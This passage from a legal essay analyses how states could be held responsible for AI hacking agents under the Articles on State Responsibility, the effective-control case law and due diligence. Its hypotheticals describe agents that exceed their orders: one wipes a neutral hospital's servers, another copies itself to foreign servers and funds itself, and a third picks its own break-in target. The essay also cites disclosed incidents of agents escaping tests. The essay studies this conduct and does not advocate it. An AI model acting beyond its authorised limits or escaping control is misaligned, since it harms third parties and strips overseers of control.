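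Lee's point is stronger when the state is no longer using the system. A military agent might copy itself to rented servers abroad, earn the money to pay for them and keep breaking into networks years after its unit has closed the operation. It would be a stretch to say that the state is still using it. The original release was the state's act, but whether a break-in five years later counts as part of that act is a question of causation and remoteness, which Gaeta's theory does not clearly answer. No publicly known agent has gone this far, and Gupta accepts that the existing rules are sufficient for today's systems. For later ones, Gupta would rely mainly on the state's duty to prevent harm.

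(Gupta also writes that Boutin absolves the state when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate. This is a misreading, because Boutin proposes her direction-or-control solution precisely so that the state would remain responsible.)

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, worries instead about fairness to the commander, who might deploy a weapon that had passed its legal review, in conditions like those of its tests, and face disciplinary or criminal charges when it malfunctioned. Pacholska suggests that the law should come to treat fully autonomous weapons as "agents" of the state, a word that appears in the commentary but not in the Articles, and apply the rules for organs to them.

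The change may not be necessary, though the worry is reasonable. Attribution identifies whose act something was, while fault concerns a person's state of mind or lack of care. A state can answer for an officer's act even if no tribunal would find the officer at fault, and the Articles do not require the state to punish anyone.

### A military agent that reaches a hospital

Suppose two states are at war. One state's cyber command deploys an agent against the other's military supply network, a lawful target, and orders it to stay within that network. Inside, the agent finds the password of a contractor that maintains computers for the enemy army and for a hospital in a neutral state. To stop the contractor from restoring the army's systems, the agent uses the password to wipe every server it can reach, including the hospital's. The hospital cancels operations and turns ambulances away.

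Ordinary malware has already caused harm beyond its intended target. American prosecutors say that NotPetya, which Russian officers aimed at Ukraine, also disrupted a hospital group in Pennsylvania.

The cyber command is a state organ, so Article 4 applies. The state will probably reply that its officers obeyed the law and that only the software went beyond its instructions. On Gaeta's account this makes no difference, because the officers used the agent in performing a state function and everything it did was part of that use.

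Article 7 leads to the same conclusion by analogy. If a human hacker in the cyber command had used the contractor's password against orders, the state would have been responsible. It would be strange if the state could improve its legal position by giving the hacker's job to software. Because this is only an analogy, a court that kept closely to the text would have to rely on Article 4 alone. The analogy is most useful as a reply to the claim that an unauthorised act can't be attributed to the state.

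### Attribution without a breach

The hospital's government still has to identify an obligation that the attack broke, and some obligations depend on what the attacking state intended or knew.

| Obligation | Do intent or knowledge matter? | Likely result for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting another state's sovereignty | Generally not | Probably a breach, if sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right |
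| Not intervening in another state's affairs | Yes in practice, because the rule requires coercion | Probably no breach, since nobody was trying to force the neutral state to do anything |
| Distinguishing civilian from military targets | Disputed | Depends on the effect of an honest mistake |
| Taking feasible precautions in an attack | Intent doesn't, but what the unit knew or could have found out does | A breach if the unit could have discovered or blocked the connection |
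| Not assisting another state's wrongful act (Article 16) | Knowledge does | Relevant only if an ally supplied the agent |

The dispute over distinction is the hardest to settle. Gaeta thinks that honest and reasonable mistakes do not excuse a state for breaking many targeting rules, including the ban on attacking civilians. Pacholska finds modest support for the opposite view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In a 2017 case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the UK High Court described distinction as a ban on *intentional* attacks against civilians.

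Pacholska illustrates the difference with an automated system defending a military base. Villagers fleeing an attack come towards the base in the dark, carrying machetes for protection, and the system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm the threat, and the commander authorises fire. If nothing more was feasible, there may be no breach. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without separate confirmation. The state has then breached both the duty to take precautions and the principle of distinction, because it did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

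In the hospital case, this reasoning means that the agent's autonomy can make the state's position worse. The state could at least argue that it made an honest mistake if the agent had asked before leaving the supply network and a careful officer had misidentified the hospital's servers, but if nobody checked, the state has to explain why not.

The state could also argue that these rules don't apply because there was no "attack". The Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, records disagreement among its experts about whether a loss of function without physical damage is enough. If wiping a server isn't an attack, the rules on distinction and precautions in attack might not apply, and the hospital's government would have to rely mostly on sovereignty.

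If no obligation was broken, the hospital's government has no right to compensation under the Articles, even though everyone agrees whose agent it was. The attacking state might still pay without admitting responsibility, as states sometimes do after attacks on civilians. Pacholska notes that no general rule makes a state liable for its inanimate objects, although special rules cover a few, such as space objects. Boutin suggests that states discuss strict liability for military AI, which would remove the need to show carelessness, though this would require new rules.

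### Force majeure and the assumption of risk

Even if there was a breach, Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to fulfill the obligation. One example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace. Gaeta thinks this is the only excuse in the Articles that might cover an unintended attack by an autonomous weapon, and doubts that a state could easily meet the conditions.

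The hospital case does not fit the conditions well. According to the commentary, an event counts as unforeseen only if it was neither foreseen nor of an easily foreseeable kind. After the accidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a military planner could hardly claim to be surprised that an agent had exceeded its limits. It was also possible to spare the hospital, since the cyber command could have blocked connections outside the target network or used a different weapon.

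The state might compare the event to a mechanical fault. Pacholska points out that lawyers usually treat a simple malfunction as force majeure but treat a design failure differently. An agent that finds a password and uses it is choosing its own steps, as it was built to do, so it has not malfunctioned. If those steps were unacceptable, the problem lies in the design or in the decision to deploy the agent.

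Article 23 also has two exceptions. Under one, the excuse is unavailable if the state's own conduct caused the situation, either alone or in combination with other factors, and here the state released the agent. The commentary leaves some room for a state that contributed to the situation in good faith without making the event any less unforeseen. This might help a state that had tested its agent thoroughly and never seen it exceed its limits, but not one that had skipped the tests.

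The other exception applies if the state assumed the risk. The commentary requires the assumption of risk to be unequivocal and directed towards the states to which the obligation is owed. A defence ministry that deployed an agent after reading test reports of agents exceeding their limits accepted the risk in the ordinary sense, but a confidential memo would not meet the legal standard, though a public undertaking might. The *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI affirms that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". That is probably too general to count as assuming a specific risk, but a state that had endorsed it would find it awkward to blame its software. The exception for the state's own conduct is therefore more likely to defeat the plea.

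A new treaty could weaken this position. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons* proposes wording that makes a state responsible for what its system does within the limits of its authorisation, whether or not a person chose the target. The state would have a defence if it could show that human control over the system scored above a set threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Wiping the hospital's servers was outside those limits, so a state with a high enough score could escape responsibility under the treaty, whereas under Articles 4 and 7 it would have no such defence, however good its controls had been.

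## Private operators and the dispute over the effective control test

Most known operators of hacking agents are companies, criminals, or people whose employer has not been identified, and few belong to a state body. If an operator is neither a state organ nor a holder of governmental powers, a victim that wants to hold a government responsible usually has to rely on Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Lawyers have argued for forty years about how much control a state must have over private people for this rule to apply. The question is harder to settle when an agent picks its own targets.

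### Instructions, direction and control

Under Article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the person or group acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. The state must be tied to the particular act, so a close general relationship isn't enough. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the act must have been an integral part of it.

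Courts and writers often treat the three terms as a single test. Kubo Mačák, in an article on cyber operations, argues that they are separate, and Chen and colleagues describe what each would involve:

- A state gives instructions when it orders or requests the conduct. The instructions needn't be detailed, but they have to cover each operation in which a violation occurred. If the private party goes beyond them, the excess is its own.
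- Direction is a continuing relationship in which the state takes the lead and guides the private party without giving express orders. Courts have said very little about it.
- Control, on the stricter view, means that the state controls the operation from start to finish and could make it fail. For example, a state might secretly contract a software company to plant malicious code in a popular program, oversee the work, and make sure that copies reach the intended targets.

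Article 7 makes a state responsible for the acts of a soldier who disobeys orders, but this rule does not extend to private parties under Article 8. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that a private party will carry them out unlawfully. Responsibility depends on whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if the state effectively controlled the operation, it is responsible for the result even if the private party ignored a particular instruction.

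### The contras, Tadić and Srebrenica

In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued, and lawyers still take the strict effective control test from the International Court of Justice's decision, *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986).

The court had evidence that the United States had selected the contras' leaders, organised, trained and equipped the force, planned operations, chosen targets and provided operational support. It first considered whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect an American organ, and found only partial dependence. It then considered whether the United States was responsible for the particular violations of humanitarian law that Nicaragua complained of. The judges thought the contras could well have committed these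 without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations during which the violations occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own planning, direction and support, and for a few acts of the contras in which it had taken part or given directions.

In 1999 the Appeals Chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia disagreed with this reasoning in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb tried for crimes committed against Bosnian Muslims in 1992. Some of the charges applied only if the war was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia. The judges gave weight to the facts that Yugoslavia paid Bosnian Serb officers' salaries, that the two armies still shared a structure and aims after formally separating, and that Yugoslavia helped direct military operations.

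The judges saw no reason to require the same high degree of control in every case. They held that "overall control" is enough for an organised armed group. The state must help plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as finance and equip it, but it need not control each operation. For individuals and unorganised groups, the judges still required specific instructions. They reasoned that a state which entrusts functions to people must answer for their actions even when they go against its directives. The United Nations reproduces the passage containing this reasoning in its collection of decisions on the Articles.

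The Commission was not persuaded that the two decisions conflicted. The tribunal tried individuals, and it had to work out which rules of war applied to Tadić. It did not have to decide whether Yugoslavia itself was responsible.

That issue reached the International Court of Justice (2007) when Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. The court accepted that Belgrade had given these forces considerable military and financial support and had paid many of their officers. But the Bosnian Serb leaders had sometimes disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which suggested they had some independence. There was also no proof that Belgrade had ordered the massacre or controlled the operation in which it happened. The court kept the effective control test, though it allowed that overall control might be suitable for deciding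 whether a war is international. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) explains that the court therefore found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide but had not committed it.

The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the effective control test was unsuitable where a state and an armed group share a criminal purpose, and preferred the overall control test. He also objected to how the court had handled the records of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, which Serbia had supplied with parts blacked out. He thought the court should either have insisted on unedited copies or drawn inferences against Serbia more freely. His objection about evidence may matter more for cyber operations than his objection to the test, because there too the accused state usually holds the best evidence about a hacking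 contractor.

Most courts and writers have followed the 2007 judgment. Chen and colleagues cite the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland as states that apply effective control to cyber operations.

### A contractor working for a ministry

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it and the FBI had seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable equipment and tried to break in, and on one day in 2024 it processed more than two million tasks. QTRouter hid where the attacks came from by passing traffic through hijacked routers and other household devices. The department said a state-sponsored group called QTFY had created and operated both platforms. A private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, employed the group. The listed victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate.

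Lee points out that human engineers built QScan years before anyone thought of giving such work to AI agents. The company's legal relationship with its clients would not change if it switched to agents, so the case is a good test of Article 8.

*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, gives the fullest account of that relationship. The company did business with at least two units of China's Ministry of State Security. Former soldiers on its staff used their connections to win contracts. Its hackers also worked in freelance networks that buy and sell access to victims' systems. The Bureau, a Canadian news site, reports that an FBI affidavit treats the ministry's payments to the company as a sign that it conducted operations for Beijing.

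This is strong evidence of a commercial relationship. How far it supports legal attribution depends on who was using the tools at the time of each attack. According to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026), the affidavit describes the ministry and the Chinese army as the main users. The agencies' advisory also finds signs that government personnel in four parts of China had used QTRouter. Any attack that officials carried out through it in the course of their work was China's own act under Article 4, so attribution would not require proof of control.

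When the company's own staff carried out the attack, Article 8 applies to each operation separately. The advisory lists attacks from May 2018 to June 2026, including attempts against NASA in August 2019 and three Energy Department laboratories in September 2024, but doesn't connect any of them to a particular client's order. A contract to get into those laboratories would be an instruction, even if it let the company choose the methods. Regular payments from the ministry would not show that it had ordered a particular attack.

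This gap matters in practice because contractors sometimes hack first and look for a buyer later. The Record quotes leaked chats in which two employees of i-Soon, another Chinese contractor, discuss targeting NATO. One says the client is "not exactly interested". The other replies that they already have material from NATO's secretary general and, because they are short of money, suggests offering it more cheaply. If i-Soon stole that material without a commission, no state instructed it to. Buying the material afterwards would probably not make the theft China's act either, because merely benefiting from an act doesn't amount to adopting it under Article 11.

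The seniority of the client matters less, because a provincial security bureau is as much a state organ as the ministry in Beijing, and its instructions would also be China's. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* relays a count of 120 i-Soon agreements, of which 66 were with police bodies, 22 with state security bodies and one with the army. One analyst found no clients above provincial level.

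The claim in the QTFY case might still fail under the overall control test. Payments are only financing, and a victim would also have to show that the ministry helped plan or supervise what the company did. It is doubtful, too, that a software company counts as an organised armed group.

The American authorities did not have to settle any of this, because they seized the domains under money-laundering law, on the theory that small payments from China, such as $85.70 to register one of the domains, had crossed into the United States to promote hacking. In October the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of two more tools, Microscan and FishHub, and again described the hackers as state-sponsored. That phrase is a political attribution that covers everything from acting on a ministry's direct order to occasionally invoicing one, and only some of these relationships meet Article 8.

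### A hacking group that the state tolerates

Suppose a dozen hackers run AI agents against hospitals and banks abroad. Their own country's police leave them alone as long as they attack only foreigners, and officials sometimes praise them on television. Under the effective control test, these facts do not make the attacks attributable to the state. Chen and colleagues list sympathy, encouragement, harbouring hackers, tolerating them, and providing money or tools as insufficient for attribution. Of these, providing money or tools comes closest to what the United States did for the contras.

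The overall control test doesn't cover the group either, because the tribunal developed it for armed groups with a structure and a chain of command, and a loose collective has neither. Agents will probably make this limit more important. A dozen barely organised people with a few thousand agents might do damage that once took a large organisation. The agents may be well coordinated, but they don't count as members of the group, because attribution concerns the conduct of human beings (Milanovic 2020).

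The state can still become responsible in several ways. If an intelligence officer asks the group to attack one particular bank, that attack is attributed to the state. If the state uses its own cyber forces to shield an attack from people trying to stop it, some experts think it has adopted the attack. If it supplies the group with a powerful agent, the supply may itself be unlawful intervention, as American support for the contras was, even though the group's attacks remain private. The state may also have breached its separate duty to prevent harm from its territory.

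### A goal from the state, targets from the agent

Suppose Chile's trade ministry hires the freight broker to find out what rival ports charge and leaves the method to the broker. The broker passes the goal on to its agent, which chooses the port in Kenya and breaks in. Nobody in the ministry had heard of this port, and nobody at the broker intended a break-in.

The 2025 Claude Code campaign was easier in this respect because people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a court would only have had to decide whether those people acted for China. In the broker's case, the ministry's role is clear, but it is hard to say whether that role amounts to control.

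On the narrower reading, controlling the goal does not amount to controlling the operation. Article 8 requires a link to the conduct itself, and the 2007 judgment requires instructions or effective control for each operation in which a violation occurs. The ministry made no decision about Kenya. The Nicaragua judgment seems to strengthen this reading, since choosing targets and planning operations in general was not enough there, and the ministry did neither. It also seems unfair to hold a government that buys market research responsible for every crime its researchers commit.

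The broader reading starts from why the contras' acts were not attributable to the United States. The contras had their own grievances and purposes, so they might have committed the same violations whatever Washington wanted. An agent generally has no purpose except the one someone has set for it. Everything the agent did in Kenya served the ministry's goal, and without that goal there would have been no operation. Instructions can count even if they are general. On this reading, the specific operation is the agent's whole run, from when the broker enters the goal to when the agent stops.

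Both readings are defensible on the existing texts, and no court has had to choose between them. The weakness of the broader reading is that Article 8 concerns the ministry's control over the broker, a human business that decided to use an agent and what the agent could reach. Gaeta's argument that using the agent is itself the act of the state is weaker here than it is for soldiers, because a soldier's official conduct is always the state's, while a contractor's is the state's only as far as the instructions or control extended.

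The narrower reading is weak because it assumes that a person always chooses the target. When a client gives a human contractor a vague goal, the contractor makes the remaining decisions, and the law can attribute them to the contractor. When an AI agent makes those decisions, no person has made them. A state could then obtain the product of a hundred break-ins by describing what it wanted and deliberately not learning how the agent got it.

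The facts could also settle many cases, whichever reading a court preferred. The most important facts seem to be whether anyone could achieve the goal lawfully and whether the ministry could watch and stop the agent.

| What the ministry did | If setting a goal is never enough | If setting a goal can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Told the broker to get into the Kenyan port's system | The state's act | The state's act |
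| Asked for the secret tariffs of ten named ports, which no port would willingly reveal | Disputed, because the request implies intrusion without ordering it | The state's act |
| Asked for cheaper freight, watched the agent work and could stop it at any time | Disputed, because the ministry could make the operation fail but did not choose it | Probably the state's act |
| Asked for a report on published prices | Private | Probably private, because the break-in clearly went beyond the task |

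In the third row, the ministry has a kind of control that Washington never had over the contras, who could ignore it and had weapons of their own. A live view of the agent's actions and a stop button come close to effective control, which Chen and colleagues describe as power over the operation from beginning to end. So agents don't always make the strict test harder to meet. But this might give a government a reason to refuse the stop button, which people worried about runaway agents would want it to have.

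Proof may also be easier than with militias, because somebody typed the goal and the agent's session record would preserve the wording. A court would not have to infer from salaries and shared officers what the state had asked for. But the broker and its hosting company would hold the record, and it might not survive long enough for Kenya to obtain it.

### Proposals for a different test

The most familiar proposal is to use the overall control test for cyber operations. The strongest argument for it is that it would be harder to evade, because it looks at the whole relationship between a state and its proxy. States work through proxies because proxies are deniable, and they can plan their involvement to stay just below the threshold of effective control while still collecting the benefits. A state that finances a hacking group and helps plan its campaigns is also more than a bystander. Chen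 and colleagues think a special rule of this kind could emerge if enough states applied it as law, but that it is too early to say this has happened.

The proposal has a gap when applied to AI agents. The Tadić judgment requires specific instructions from the state when the operator is an individual, and a person running a hundred agents alone is still an individual. The proposal would therefore cover a state that supervises an organised company of hackers but might not cover one that supervises a single person using many agents.

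Another proposal would shift some of the burden of proof from the victim to the accused state. If Kenya showed that an agent belonged to a Chilean company with a government contract, for example, Chile would have to show that the contract had nothing to do with the attack. This is attractive because Chile, unlike Kenya, can read the contract, question the staff and order the company to produce its logs. The law moved a little in this direction in the Corfu Channel case. The court refused to presume that Albania was responsible just because the mines were in its waters, but it allowed the United Kingdom to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

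A presumption based only on an attack coming from a country's territory would be dangerous. QTRouter existed to make attacks seem to come from somewhere else, and Greig reports that the group had exploited devices in more than 130 countries. Any of those countries could have had to prove its innocence. A presumption makes more sense once investigators have identified the operator and some tie to the government, but there is little sign of agreement even on that. The Chinese lawyers in Chen's group think the victim should generally produce the evidence, in or out of court. Their European colleagues confine the burden of proof in its technical sense to formal proceedings, but they also expect an accuser to substantiate its claim.

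Rodríguez Bustamante (2026), in *Responsabilidad internacional del Estado ante armas autónomas y ciberoperaciones*, argues that the law has no real gap but is hard to apply. Effective control may be impossible to prove when a system acts by itself, so control should also include designing, training and supervising the system. States should have to keep systems traceable and their effects foreseeable, and should have duties during design, deployment and use. A state that never tested a system for reliability, or left no way for a person to intervene, could then be responsible for that omission.

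Traceability would produce the missing evidence before any dispute began. If Chile had to ensure that its contractors' agents kept complete logs, Kenya could ask for the log, and Chile would have breached its duty if it had none. The proposal is weaker on private operators. Rodríguez Bustamante writes mainly about armed conflict and states' own weapons. In the broker's case, a French company designed the model and a Chilean business deployed it, so counting design and training as control would point to the wrong parties unless the ministry had done some of that work itself.

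The Tripartite Attribution Framework takes a different approach and breaks attribution into separate findings. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, define them as follows:

1. The technical finding is that forensic evidence from several independent sources shows that a system under a particular state's effective control carried out the operation.
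2. The operational finding is that a documented authorisation identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system.
3. The command finding is that the commander who authorised the system knew what sort of thing it would do, or ought to have known, and did not take reasonable steps to stop anyone using it unlawfully.

The framework's main attraction is that no finding implies another, so an accuser has to say exactly how far the evidence goes. For QTFY, the published evidence is fairly firm on whose tools they were, partial on who used them on a given day, and almost nonexistent on who gave the orders, differences that the term "state-sponsored" does not capture.

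Malik and colleagues tried the framework on three operations. The technical finding was strong for Stuxnet and resolved for NotPetya, but weak for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure whose hackers avoided leaving recognisable tools. The operational and command findings failed for all three, because no public record shows who authorised what. That is a serious limitation. The operational finding requires a document that a guilty state will normally keep secret, so in practice the framework is better at describing ignorance than at ending it. (Malik and colleagues add a fourth, non-legal level, under which governments would notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising such a system. That could at least create records at home.)

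The framework also assumes that a state organ fielded the system, so private operators remain under the old test. Its command finding comes from the criminal law of commanders' responsibility, which covers individual guilt and does not settle whether a company's conduct is attributable to a state. Separate findings on the agent, the broker and the ministry would still be a useful way to divide the evidence in the broker's case, so long as nobody treats the result as a ruling under Article 8.

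### The case for keeping the strict test

Defenders of effective control start from the principle that a state is responsible for its own conduct. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the overall control test stretched the connection between the conduct of a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". If financing a group and helping to plan its general campaign were enough, every act the group committed during that campaign would be attributed to the state, including acts the state did not know about and would have forbidden.

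Agents make this worry more serious. Human proxies sometimes depart from their sponsors' wishes, but the accidents of 2026 show that agents can break into systems without anyone wanting them to. The more often that happens, the more often a loose test would blame a state for something that no person chose. Supporters of a looser test can reply that sponsors also know this, and that a government which pays for unsupervised agents has accepted the risk. That reply is strong when a ministry was warned and carried on, but weak when it simply bought a service.

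Attribution also determines whom a victim may lawfully act against. Suppose a government funds a hacking group and helps it plan a campaign against a neighbour's censors, and the group's AI agents, unasked, shut down a hospital in a third country. Under the overall control test, the third country could take countermeasures against the government and, if the damage were grave enough to count as an armed attack, might claim a right to use force in self-defence. The government, which never chose the hospital as a target, might well retaliate. The stricter effective control test keeps the third country's dispute mostly with the hackers, so many governments that fund foreign groups or hire private security firms have an interest in preserving it.

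The defenders add that a strict test doesn't let sponsors escape responsibility, since a state can still be responsible for its own support, as the United States was, or for failing to prevent the harm, as Serbia was. This is true, but the victim can receive much less compensation on those grounds. Bosnia got none for Srebrenica, because the court was not satisfied that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried to stop it. Kenya could face the same difficulty. If the break-in were Chile's own act, Chile would owe the cost of repairing the port's database. If Chile had only failed to supervise the broker, Kenya might also have to show that proper supervision would have stopped an agent that broke in within minutes by guessing a password.

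## The view that states must prevent harm by agents run from their territory

If a ministry hires a broker whose AI agent chooses to carry out a break-in, the ministry can dispute every link between itself and the break-in. Many international lawyers think the victim should often pursue the host state, from whose territory the agent was run, instead of trying to prove those links. In their view, states owe each other a duty of due diligence, which requires a host state to take reasonable steps to stop people using its territory to harm other states. A state that fails to do so is responsible for its own inaction. The victim does not have to show that the state controlled the agent or the operator, because the state's legislators, regulators and police are all state organs.

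Japan's government made this argument for cyber operations in 2021. It wrote that a victim may be able to hold the state of origin responsible for a lack of diligence even without proving that the operation was attributable to any state.

The approach suits accidents, because it applies whether someone ordered the break-in, hijacked the agent or lost control of it. But investigators still have to find out where the agent ran, which can be as hard as identifying the operator. The Chinese platform, for example, hid its attacks behind hijacked devices in more than 130 countries. An agent may also have more than one host state. In the port example, the agent's program ran in Chile and its model in Singapore, so Kenya might have a claim against either or both.

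### From the Corfu Channel to climate change

In its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The case arose after mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors in October 1946. The Court concluded that Albania knew of the mines because evidence showed that it watched the channel closely and that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying them. Albania also had the ships in sight for nearly two hours before the first explosion and could have warned them.

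According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, the judgment suggests two conditions: the state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The court later used the same reasoning to find Iran responsible for failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran in the period before Iran adopted the militants' conduct as its own.

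The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding guide by an international group of lawyers, applies the rule to hacking. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The lawyers generally thought that the duty applies once an operation is under way or somebody has taken material steps towards it. They rejected a general duty to take preventive measures before that point.

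The court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change goes much further. Some governments had argued that states don't answer for the emissions of private companies. The judges replied that due diligence requires states to regulate those companies, so a state can be responsible for failing to regulate them even if their conduct isn't attributed to it. The judges expected states to pass laws, enforce them and stay vigilant enough to make them effective. States must also assess risks in advance, seek the scientific information they need, and act on plausible signs of danger without waiting for certainty.

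The difference matters for AI agents because they can act quickly. The agent in the Medicare case apparently finished its break-in within about an hour. Under the Tallinn rules, a host state would usually have nothing left to stop by the time it learned of such a break-in. Under the climate opinion's approach, the state could have failed in its duty months earlier, for example by letting companies run unmonitored hacking tests on machines with internet access.

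It isn't clear that the climate opinion's approach applies. The opinion isn't binding, and it concerns the environment, where states have long accepted a duty to prevent significant harm. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Penelope Ridings, the New Zealand barrister who is studying due diligence for the International Law Commission, asked whether the court had allowed for a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests or had only described a standard of conduct that applies to particular obligations. If the court only described a standard, Kenya would first have to find an obligation it applies to, and the obvious candidate is the older rule from Corfu Channel.

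### Knowledge, harm, capacity and measures

A state has actual knowledge of an operation if, for example, its intelligence service sees it or the victim's government reports it. It has constructive knowledge if it should have known. The classic example is Corfu Channel, where the judges inferred Albania's knowledge from circumstances, and the Tallinn experts also accepted this kind of knowledge. It is less clear what the state has to know. Corfu Channel concerned a particular minefield, which for an AI agent would correspond to a particular operation. The climate opinion is about general risks, such as, for AI, the risk that agents of a certain kind tend to escape from their tests.

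The harm must also be serious enough. The Tallinn experts required "serious adverse consequences" but set no precise threshold, and the Dutch government has said these need not include physical damage. Environmental law requires only "significant" harm, which the International Law Commission has described as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. In the climate opinion, the judges considered probability and severity together, so a small chance of grave harm can be enough. They also counted the cumulative effect of many acts that would be insignificant alone. If the Kenyan port restored its database from a backup within a day, the harm might be significant but not serious.

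The third element is capacity, since a state can't be careless about something it has no power over. The judges in the climate case expected more of states with greater resources and accepted that a state might not be at fault if it lacked the means to act. But they said limited means don't justify undue delay or a general exemption.

Finally, the state must take reasonable measures. This is an obligation of conduct, so a state that did everything it could isn't responsible if the harm happened anyway. During an incident, the measures might include ordering a provider to suspend an account and preserve its logs, seizing a server, or warning the victim.

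The measures a state could take beforehand are more open to argument. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* recommends testing agents before and after deployment, detecting failures, limiting what agents can do and keeping enough human oversight of high-stakes decisions. It says international law "arguably" already requires states to take care over agents developed and deployed in their territory, whether harm comes from malfunction or misuse.

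Under the climate opinion, states should use readily available technology, and current standards, even non-binding ones, help define what diligence requires. On that approach, the legal minimum would rise as laboratories agree on better ways to contain their test agents.

### Does the duty bind states in cyberspace?

Governments have at least agreed on a voluntary norm. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including Americans, Britons, Russians, Chinese and Israelis, recommended that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. A second group explained in 2021 that "knowingly" covers a state that is aware of the act or has been notified of it in good faith. That state should take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but it need not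 monitor everything on its territory. A state that ignores a voluntary norm doesn't break international law, so a victim can't claim reparation for that alone.

The disagreement is over whether there is also a binding duty. The main published positions are as follows.

| State | Year | Position on a binding duty in cyberspace |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2019 | Accepts it, and holds that breaking it can be a wrongful act in its own right |
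| France | 2019 | Accepts it |
| Germany | 2021 | Accepts it |
| Japan | 2021 | Accepts it, and sees it as a way round problems of attribution |
| Australia | 2021 | Says that a state aware of a wrongful act, and able to end it, "should" take reasonable steps |
| New Zealand | 2020 | Not yet convinced that a specific cyber duty exists |
| Israel | 2020 | Has not seen enough state practice for a customary rule |
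| United Kingdom | 2021 | Sees too little state practice for a specific cyber rule |
| United States | 2021 | Has not found the practice and legal conviction needed for a general duty |

The African Union's 2024 common position also treats due diligence as an obligation, so Kenya has endorsed that view. Chile took a similar view in a 2020 inquiry by the legal committee of the Organization of American States. The port authority's government could therefore argue about whether Chile had met the standard without first having to prove that the standard exists.

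Governments that doubt the duty point out that customary law requires a general practice that states follow because they believe they are legally bound to. The British government reasons that if states chose to describe due diligence as a non-binding norm, there can't yet be enough practice for a specific rule. The usual reply is that the Corfu Channel judgment laid down a general rule, not limited to ships and mines, that doesn't need to be established again for each new technology. A voluntary norm can also exist alongside a legal rule on the same subject.

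The reply seems stronger as an argument about the general rule, but it doesn't establish the details. In June 2026 UNIDIR still listed as unsettled the duty's legal status, the conduct expected of states, how much a state must know, and how serious the harm must be. The doubters also include the United States, home to many of the leading AI developers.

The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. According to its summary *Due diligence in international law* (2025), the Commission put the topic on its long-term programme in 2024 and began work in 2025, with Ridings in charge. When the members discussed her first report in July 2026, Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, called due diligence one of the most complex issues in international law. States were due to discuss the report at the General Assembly from 26 October.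 According to Ridings, they were also asked for examples of their practice to help with the second report.

### Due diligence as a general rule of responsibility

International lawyers distinguish primary rules, which set out what states must do, from secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible for breaking a primary rule and the consequences. The Articles on State Responsibility contain secondary rules, such as the tests for attributing private conduct to a state. Due diligence is normally part of a primary rule, so a victim has to identify a specific obligation that requires it.

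Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, proposes making due diligence a secondary rule too, which could change when states are responsible for private conduct. The International Law Commission discussed the idea while drafting the Articles but left it out. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that the Commission created several of its secondary rules by generalising from primary ones, and that lawyers could develop due diligence in the same way.

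The idea dates back to at least 1913, when the British Foreign Office told its consuls that a government unable to control an insurgency was liable for damage by the insurgents only if it had been negligent and might have prevented it. This guidance treated negligence as a general condition for liability, without identifying the specific obligation the government had broken.

The rule would appeal to victims of AI agents because they could rely on due diligence without arguing over whether Corfu Channel covers hacking. If it also attributed private conduct to a careless state, Chile might owe Kenya compensation for the break-in itself, not just for poor supervision of the broker.

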